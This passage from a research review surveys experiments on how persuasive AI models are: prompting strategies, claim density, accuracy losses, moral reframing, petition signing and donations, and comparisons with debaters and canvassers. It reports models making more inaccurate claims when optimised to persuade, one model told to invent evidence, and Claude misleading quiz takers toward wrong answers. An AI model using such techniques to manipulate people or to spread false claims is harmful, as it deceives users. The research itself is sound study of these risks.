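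Hackenburg and colleagues caution that strategies such as storytelling and deep canvassing may be at a particular disadvantage when an AI system uses them, for example because people see AI as less empathic. Their evidence shows that these strategies were less effective when these models used them, not that they are less effective in general. The newest models in the experiment date from spring 2025, and later ones may be better at moral reframing.

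The mixture and debate strategies also don't fit a simple contrast between morals and facts. The debate prompt lists appeals to fairness, authority and morality among 13 rhetorical devices, and the mixture prompt includes moral reframing as an option. Both strategies beat the basic prompt by more than a point. Moral appeals may therefore work well in a conversation that also contains plenty of evidence, though this experiment cannot show how much they contributed.

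### Claim density and persuasion

Claim density, which Hackenburg and colleagues call information density, is the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. They had GPT-4o extract these claims from the models' messages, leaving out obvious statements and common knowledge. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

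The researchers then averaged the number of claims and the final opinions for each strategy in each round. Strategies with more claims tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.09 (weak) to 0.99 (almost perfect), because the experiment had only eight strategies, despite its thousands of participants. The estimated slope is more precise, at 0.30 points of opinion for each extra claim (0.23 to 0.38).

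In the second conversation of Study 1, the information strategy produced 6.4 more claims than the basic prompt. This slope predicts an advantage of 1.9 points for that difference, and the actual advantage was 2.7. In Study 3, the strategy produced 17.5 more claims, which predicts an advantage of 5.2 points, but the actual advantage was only 2.8. Extra claims probably matter less once a conversation already has many of them.

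The number of claims doesn't fully explain how persuasive a strategy is either. In Study 3, the norms and mixture strategies both averaged about 12 claims per conversation, but norms did 0.9 points worse than the basic prompt and the mixture did 1.9 points better. Facts about what other people think apparently persuade less than a similar number of facts about the policy.

A second intervention supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. For two open-weight Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps a better choice of arguments.

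Across all randomised conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. For models that AI companies had trained for release, such as GPT-4.5, the figure is 75%. Both figures are associations, because the researchers randomised the prompts and not the number of claims. The information prompt also included instructions to correct misconceptions, explain abstract ideas with analogies, cite studies and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. Any of these instructions could have made the messages more persuasive.

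Participants' own reports support the emphasis on information. Strategies that made people feel they had learned more also changed their opinions more, with a correlation of 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00). However, people may say they learned a lot because a conversation changed their mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that claim density also predicted human persuaders' success, and that persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

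### The cost in accuracy

Claim density includes false claims as well as true ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The claims averaged 77, and 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

The most persuasive models became less accurate when the researchers told them to use information:

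| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, Study 2 | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, Study 3 | 72% | 82% |

Two versions of GPT-4o showed a similar trade-off. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Since the two are thought to be the same size, OpenAI's later training probably explains both changes.

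Hackenburg and colleagues favour the view that false claims are a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason these models persuade so well. They told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to invent evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test of whether lies help, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Among those with the same total number of claims, the ones with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the studies.

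The researchers also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, then measured their actual effect. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, compared with an average of 9.4 for all conversations. The selected conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for all conversations.

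### Personalisation

Moral reframing is a kind of personalisation because it adapts a message to what a reader values. Hackenburg and colleagues tested other kinds separately from the eight strategies. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In others, the researchers used personal details such as age, gender, education, ideology and party to train either the persuading model or the model that selected its replies.

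Personalisation raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), from a baseline of 8.5, and no version of it added more than a point. The extra details may have added so little because even the generic models were replying to what the user had just written, so their conversations were already partly personal.

Earlier work had raised higher expectations of personalisation. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages ChatGPT had tailored to readers' psychological traits, including their moral foundations, were more influential than untailored messages. Hackenburg and colleagues cite that paper among those that emphasise the power of personalised AI persuasion. Their own estimate is much more precise, but it doesn't directly contradict Matz's result on moral foundations, because none of the personal details they gave the models measured moral values. A participant's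 written explanation could reveal those values only if the participant happened to mention them.

### A conversation matched to moral foundations

One experiment did measure participants' moral foundations first. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, had 2,877 US adults complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in November 2024. A random half then discussed transgender rights with GPT-4o for about six exchanges. The researchers gave the model each person's scores and told it to ask about the person's views, acknowledge their values and argue for transgender rights in terms of those values. The control group had no conversation.

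The estimated effects in the table are adjusted for participants' characteristics and for dropout. Warmth is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other two outcomes are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Immediately (95% interval) | One week later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward transgender people | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Support for transgender rights | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
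| Willingness to act, such as by signing a petition | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |

Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects faded considerably within a week. This is clearest for willingness to act. The estimate for policy support did not shrink, but its interval widened to include zero because more than half of the participants did not return, so it is uncertain whether that effect faded. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of their GPT-4o conversations remained after a month.

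Dropout also weakens the evidence for immediate effects. During the first session, 12.2% of the conversation group left, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If people who disliked the model's arguments were more likely to leave, the results would overstate how much the conversations persuaded people. Under the worst-case assumption about who left, only the effect on willingness to act stays above zero.

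Even without dropout, the experiment could not show that matching arguments to participants' values helped, because the conversation group also differed from the control group in having a conversation and in reading arguments for transgender rights. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed a group that discussed the same issue without moral matching.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the moral foundations in each conversation to check how well the model followed its instructions. Roughly nine in ten conversations emphasised fairness most, although participants' own priorities varied much more. The model adapted only slightly to those priorities. Moving from the lowest to the highest possible participant loyalty score increased loyalty's share of the model's moral emphasis by about 6 percentage points. The model's two main foundations matched both of the participant's in 36%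 of conversations, one in 48% and neither in 16%.

This gives some support to the caveat about moral reframing by models. GPT-4o was also one of the main models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, where it had to infer people's values from a few messages. If it defaulted to appeals to fairness even with a questionnaire to work from, it probably did so there too, and many of the conversations labelled as moral reframing may have used appeals that were poorly matched to the users' values.

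Participants whose top two foundations matched the model's became 4.8 points warmer on average than those with no match (standard error 1.9), after adjusting for initial warmth, ideology, care and fairness scores, and other factors. But the model relied on fairness, so people who already valued fairness were more likely to match, and they may be easier to persuade about transgender rights for reasons the adjustments missed. After a week, matching no longer predicted any additional gain.

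The model's moral appeals in this experiment also included facts. A sample dialogue for people who value authority refers to leading medical organisations' guidelines supporting transgender healthcare, and the one for people who value care refers to high rates of depression and anxiety. A participant could have found either message persuasive as evidence, without feeling any particular compassion or respect for authority.

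### Opinions and actions

All of these results concern what people say about an issue, not whether they act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After talking with a model for about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form.

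Conversations about the petition raised the share of people who signed it by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic. The second experiment randomly assigned eight strategies, including stirring emotion, helping people plan exactly how they would act (implementation intentions), moving from small commitments to larger ones, and describing how much difference a signature would make. Another strategy was the information prompt from the earlier work, and one let the model combine them all.

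The combined strategy raised petition signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions (21.2) and escalating commitments (20.6). The information prompt raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, even though it was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions about the petition.

In both experiments, opinions changed more in conditions where people reported learning more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16, neither statistically different from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading and mobilising are different tasks. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. Someone who agrees with a petition doesn't need more reasons to agree, but may sign if a conversation makes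 the next step clear.

They also found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinion and its effect on signing (0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment, 0.18 across eight in the other). With so few conditions, however, they could have missed a fairly strong correlation. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the second figure runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The information prompt's different ranking on the two outcomes is more convincing evidence, because the strategies' effects on signing differed by more than chance would readily produce (p = 0.002).

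Moral reframing was not one of the eight strategies, so it is unknown whether a model that uses it would get more people to sign. One reason to test it is that the exercise about sacred landscapes in the climate trial by Goldwert and colleagues was among the best of 17 interventions for increasing advocacy. Moral appeals may be better at getting supporters to act than at persuading opponents.

### How frames and facts can both matter

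Most experiments with human-written messages compared a matched moral appeal with a mismatched one, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared telling a model to use moral reframing with telling it to give evidence or giving it no particular instructions. The two sets of results are compatible, since a matched appeal can be more persuasive than a mismatched one and still less persuasive than a message full of facts.

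Missing facts may explain a little under half of moral reframing's 0.78-point shortfall, by a rough estimate from the published figures. Averaged over the four rounds, with more weight on the more precise ones, the moral prompt produced about 1.1 fewer claims than the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, this would reduce persuasion by about 0.3 points. The rest of the shortfall could come from the opening questions, poor matching or the moral language itself. The estimate is only suggestive, because the slope of 0.30 comes from the same eight strategies and also reflects other differences between them.

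The moral words in models' messages may still make them more persuasive than the facts alone would. These experiments cannot show whether they do, because none varied the moral appeal while holding the facts constant.

Such an experiment would need six kinds of message and a control group. Three kinds would contain many factual claims, and three would contain only a few. Within each set of three, one would have no moral appeal, one would appeal to a moral foundation the reader holds strongly, and one would appeal to a foundation the reader holds weakly. The researchers would measure readers' moral foundations beforehand so that the model would not have to ask about them during the conversation.

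In the carbon tax example, every reader in the many-claims half would learn the same facts about petrol prices, emissions and air pollution. Some would also read "whoever makes the mess should pay", which expresses fairness without adding a fact to check. The researchers would need to keep the messages equal in length, perhaps by adding neutral sentences to the versions without an appeal. They would also need people to confirm that each message conveyed the intended foundation, because GPT-4o tends to return to fairness and the instructions alone wouldn't be reliable.

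If only the facts affect persuasion, the three versions within each half would be equally persuasive, and the half with more claims would persuade more. If matching matters too, the matched appeal would persuade more than both the mismatched appeal and the version with no appeal, even when the facts are the same. If the only effect is that a mismatched appeal puts readers off, it would persuade less than the other two, which would be about equal. The experiment could also show whether a moral appeal helps only when a message contains few facts.

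The number of participants needed would depend on which of these questions the experiment was designed to answer. The standard errors in Hackenburg and colleagues' results imply that opinions vary by about 16 points around what people's earlier answers predict. For an 80% chance of detecting a one-point benefit from a matched appeal, averaged over messages with many and few facts, each of the six groups would need about 2,000 people. Detecting a one-point difference in that benefit between fact-rich and fact-poor messages would take about 8,000 per group, or 48,000 in total, which is fewer than the 76,977 participants in the *Science* paper. Offering everyone a real petition to sign afterwards would show whether the messages also lead people to act.

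## Experiments that compare model and human persuaders

Varying a model's instructions shows which ones make it more persuasive, but not whether a person would do better at the same task. Researchers who have compared the two tested models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.6 against crowd workers, foreign propagandists, campaign consultants and world debating champions. These choices explain much of the apparent disagreement in their results.

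### Single messages

The early comparisons used texts that people read once. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on 4,829 Americans in late 2022. In two of their three experiments, participants read a message by a model, a message by an ordinary member of the public, or an unrelated text. The models' messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points out of 100, and the human messages by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the true gap in either case could be a point or two. The third experiment tested only model messages, on a carbon tax and three other policies, and they raised support by 3.2 points on average.

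About 94% of the people who read a model's message assumed that a human had written it. Compared with readers of the human messages, though, they rated the author as better informed, more logical, less angry and much less inclined to tell stories. The two groups gave their authors similar ratings for being moral. These ratings don't measure the number of moral appeals in a message, but they might have differed if the models had used far more moral language.

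GPT-3 also came close to professional propagandists. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles that investigators had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write new articles on the same topics. Among 8,221 US adults, 24.4% agreed with the articles' claims without reading anything, 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version. Excluding two of GPT-3's 18 articles that never made the intended claim raised its figure to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly below the original. With improved prompts, the best of three GPT-3 articles on each topic produced 52.7% agreement, but the researchers used the same results to choose the best articles, so this figure is probably too high.

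The comparison with political consultants bears more directly on moral reframing. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write messages for and against positions on vaccine mandates, election rigging and deportations. It wrote some in the language of Democrats, some in the language of Republicans and some in no particular role. The researchers expected messages in the voice of the reader's own party to persuade more, partly because such messages would draw on that party's moral values. Across 4,955 Americans, they found no significant benefit. Compared with messages written in no role, the matched messages did 1.2 points better when arguing for a position and 1.3 points worse when arguing against one, and both differences could be due to chance.

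This is weak evidence against reframing, because readers identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time. Its imitations may have been based on errors or stereotypes about what partisans value. When GPT-4 wasn't assigned a role, its messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against one. The advantage came mainly from right-leaning messages, such as those against vaccine mandates, while the two were about equal on left-leaning messages. Perhaps these consultants were worse at arguing for right-leaning positions.

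### The pooled average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, including those by Bai and Goldstein, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that difference is half a point.

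The results vary a good deal around the average. By the usual measure, about three quarters of this variation reflects real differences between the studies, and the rest reflects chance. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the choice of model, the topic, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation. No factor explained it on its own, but together the three explained 82% of it. Models did better in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics.

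The combined analysis is fragile, as Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge. It estimates six numbers from only twelve results, and a statistical model that flexible can fit well by chance. It also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4 when the other factors are held constant, which is hard to believe. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average doesn't include the newer language models that have since done better.

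### A debate and a quiz

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

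The best-known result is that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than people "64.4% of the time". This figure comes from a statistical analysis, which estimated that the odds of ending up in greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher after debating this version of GPT-4 than after debating a person who had no personal information. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%, so the figure isn't the share of opponents that GPT-4 won over.

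The probability is the chance that someone who debated GPT-4 agreed more with their opponent afterwards than someone who debated a person, leaving out pairs who agreed equally. If half of all pairs tied, the person who debated GPT-4 would agree more in about 32% of all pairs, and the person who debated a human in 18%. Converting from odds can also make the probability slightly too high when answers have five levels instead of two. GPT-4's advantage averaged 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

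Without personal information, GPT-4 had no significant lead over people. Its estimated odds were 21.9% higher, but the interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 persuaded significantly better with the information than without it (P = 0.04), but withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) after finding a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, so the experiment does not establish that personalisation helped.

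People also wrote longer texts than GPT-4, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. GPT-4 relied more on logic and facts, while people told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent. When GPT-4 wrote these short texts without knowing anything about its opponent, it had no clear lead, which fits later evidence that models gain much of their advantage from writing more. But with 50 debates in each of the 12 conditions, Salvi and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate lead.

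In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten quiz questions correctly while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. A control group took the quiz alone. Because the questions had correct answers, moral appeals have little to do with them.

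| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than people at both helping and misleading quiz takers. Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was better than people at misleading quiz takers but not significantly better overall. That comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

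Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank during the quiz, from about 13 percentage points on the first question to about 4 on the last. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that people who had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one then followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They found no such drop with human persuaders. An experiment with a single conversation may therefore overstate the influence of a model that people use repeatedly and catch making mistakes.

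Claude typed about 70 words per question and people typed 14. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident wording also helped, because Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and chats with more of these words were more persuasive. In the experiments with expert persuaders, however, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models used fewer such words than people did, and that adjusting for them did not reduce the models' lead.

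### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Political campaigns already persuade people with short videos, so a chatbot is useful to them only if it persuades people better. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as video advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

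Newer chatbots did better in a follow-up with 19,145 participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured the percentage of people who supported a policy at all, rather than their positions on a scale. In August 2025, conversations with four chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a human advocate's video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots also raised opposition to a 15-dollar minimum wage by 13.6 points. The video on that issue failed to load, so the comparable estimate for a video, 5.9 points, comes from the group's earlier work. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of the four chatbots on both issues.

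This comparison would be useful to a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a video. It doesn't show that the chatbots argue better than people, because a typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, several times what an advocate can say in a minute.

### Lay people, debaters and canvassers

In the largest comparison, human persuaders used the same medium as the models and had strong reasons to do well. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments, three on opinions and one on donations. In the opinion experiments, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions on scales from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with GPT-4o. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a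 person or a model.

The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with the information prompt that had worked best in the *Science* experiments. They faced four main groups of people:

- Random lay people came from an online survey pool and could earn a 10-pound bonus.
- Selected lay people were among the best of 1,154 contestants in a four-round persuasion tournament.
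- Elite debaters had all reached the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.
- Professional canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and received 140 pounds an hour.

The last three groups also competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds.

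| Persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control, in points | Models' lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected lay people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The models moved opinion by about 13 points. The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as random lay people, so practice and selection clearly help, but the models were still much more persuasive than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, and even the best individual moved opinion by 9.9 points. The models led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking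 with someone from one of the human groups.

Canvassers and debaters normally speak aloud, so they may be less persuasive when typing to a stranger. The chat platform also blocked copying and pasting, which kept people from using AI-generated text but also from using prepared notes. Friends, doctors and others whom the audience already trusts might do better than any of these groups.

### Coaching people and slowing the models

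To try to close the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only about 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance. The gap between the debaters and the models in the same experiment was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

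Slowing the models worked better. Elite debaters had written replies averaging 54 words and spent about 95 seconds on each, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the constrained condition, the researchers delayed the models' replies by about 92 seconds and told them to keep their messages as short as the debaters'.

Models are bad at keeping to a word count, so Hackenburg and colleagues reset the target every day. They used this formula:

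new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words per message and a model averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample. The model's target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. The constrained models averaged 55 words per message overall, close enough for a fair comparison.

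When limited to human speed and length, the models tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits reduced the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points. People did not cut these conversations short, so fewer turns don't explain the reduction. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the constrained or unconstrained models, so this is strong evidence that speed and length cause most of the models' lead over the best human persuaders.

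### How far factual claims explain the lead

The constraint changed several things at once, so it is harder to tell why the longer messages were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think the reason was the number of fact-checkable claims, which fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation under the constraint, and they offer three pieces of evidence for this.

After talking with a constrained model, people gave ratings about 12 points lower out of 100 for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for how well the model understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation were only 6 or 7 points lower. This suggests that the constraint mainly reduced the information people received, although people may also have rated the arguments lower because they were less persuaded.

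Claim density also predicted persuasion across the 13 groups of people and models in the first two experiments. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasive effects. On this scale, doubling the claims from 5 to 10 counts as much as doubling them from 20 to 40. When the analysis included both the number of claims and the number of words, the number of claims predicted persuasion better.

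The third piece of evidence is that, with the constrained models left out, people were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than models at the same claim density (interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more). Claim density can thus account statistically for nearly all of the gap.

The constrained models fit this account less well. Judging from the coaching figures, debaters made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching and between 4 and 5 afterwards. The constrained models made about 12, more than twice as many, but were no more persuasive. When the analysis includes these models, people are estimated to be 1.4 points more persuasive than models that make equally many claims (−0.1 to 3.0). That result is borderline, but it suggests that people may persuade more with each claim. They might choose their facts better, or add something that a count of claims leaves out, such as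 a moral appeal or a story.

Chen and colleagues report a clearer exception. The information prompt from the *Science* experiments made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in their study. Pooled over both issues, its effect was 12.7 points with that prompt and 17.1 with a plain instruction to persuade, a difference too large to put down to chance. The other three chatbots in the same experiment did slightly better with the prompt, by 0.7 to 1.8 points. The GPT-4.1 result shows that an instruction to concentrate on facts can backfire, but it doesn't refute the claim-density account, because asking for facts is not the same as randomising the number of claims.

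To isolate the effect of claims, an experimenter could have a model write long replies with only a few facts. If those replies persuaded as well as the ordinary ones, length would matter rather than the number of claims. Without such a test, moral appeals are also a possible explanation. A 294-word reply has room for several facts and an appeal to care or fairness, and cutting it to 55 words probably removes some of both. The analysis that accounts for the models' lead includes the number of claims but no measure of moral language.

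Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why making more claims would make a message more persuasive. Each claim may add a little. Readers may instead take many arguments as a sign of a strong case, as the students did in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment when the exam would not affect them. Or a long list may persuade because it is more likely to include the one argument a particular reader cares about. A model that gives a dozen facts about a carbon tax might mention children's asthma, polluters' profits and dependence on foreign oil, and so appeal to care, fairness and loyalty without any information about the reader. Some of the effect attributed to claim density would then be due to moral matching.

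### Stories, values and listening

Human persuaders could choose their own approach. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. In these conversations, they were no more persuasive than in the ones led by facts, and they trailed the models by 6.0 points (4.4 to 7.6).

This result is some evidence against the possibility that moral reframing did poorly in the *Science* experiments only because a language model was using it. The people who said they relied on such methods gained no advantage from them either.

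The evidence is limited. The persuaders chose their own approaches, and those who were poor at using facts may have turned to stories or values for that reason. The category also combines three approaches, so averaging them could hide a benefit from appealing to values. Persuaders also described their own conversations, and someone who spoke mostly about fairness might have cited several facts too. The result is evidence against replacing facts with values in a typed conversation, but it doesn't show whether adding a moral appeal to the facts helps.

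### Donations

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose a task that suited the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of 18 canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The control group had a conversation on a non-political topic.

Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6, a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). Claude got more people to give, and those who gave donated more. The paper's abstract describes Claude as more than three times as effective, but the true ratio could be quite different, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Participants were also donating from a one-pound windfall provided by the researchers, which is easier to give away than their own money.

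Claude was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In the petition experiments, facts about the issue had been the weakest way to get signatures, so information may move people to act mainly when it concerns the results of acting. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on empathy and on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion and helping people plan how to give. Someone who has just decided to donate may rate the persuader highly on everything, so these ratings don't show which technique worked.

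Facts about what a pound buys for a hungry child also appeal to care, so the experiment cannot separate the two.

### What remains after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from all four experiments to answer again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people did so 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation, in points | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) |
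|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). About 14% of the models' effect remained, compared with more than a third after one month in the *Science* experiments.

An effect still detectable after so long is unlikely to come only from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Under the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes formed without much thought should fade sooner, so if the language models had succeeded only by overwhelming people with text, their effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effects. Instead, the models' effects kept 14% of their initial size, compared with 5% for the human persuaders, although the human figure is too uncertain to show that the models' effects last proportionally longer.

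When participants received another pound about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could detect no effect on donations of the earlier conversation with either Claude or a canvasser. These experiments don't test whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect, which someone running a campaign would want to know.

### Knowing that the persuader is an AI

People may behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Tomaino describes experiments conducted with Jung in which a model discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and argued against each participant's view. Some participants believed they were chatting with an AI and others with a person, but the same kind of model wrote all the replies. Those who believed their chat partner was an AI argued back less and were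 persuaded more.

Tomaino thinks this happens because people see little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. The effect may be smaller on political issues, since participants presumably care more about abortion or immigration than about when to exercise.

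Salvi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their debates. People who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with that opponent afterward. But they formed this belief during the debate, so they might have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. Adjusting for the belief only slightly reduced the advantage of GPT-4 with personal information, from 81% higher odds to 70%.

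These findings make the tie between constrained models and debaters harder to interpret. People rated the constrained models as 7.5 points more human-like than the ordinary ones. If people argued back more because they thought they were talking to a person, that would explain part of the 4.2 points the models lost, rather than missing facts. The longer gaps between short messages also gave people more time to think of objections.

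Labelling a single message as AI-generated seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages by GPT-4o on four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. Messages labelled as written by an expert AI model moved support 1.0 point less than those labelled as written by a human policy expert, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more. AI-labelled and unlabelled messages differed by only 0.1 points. Older readers, however, were persuaded less by messages with the AI label than by those with the human label.

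This is compatible with Tomaino's result, since a reader of a single message has nobody to argue with. An AI label may also have opposite effects that partly cancel out. Stanford University (2025) reports that Zakary Tormala and Louise Lu found people more receptive to opposing views when they believed an AI had written the message, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

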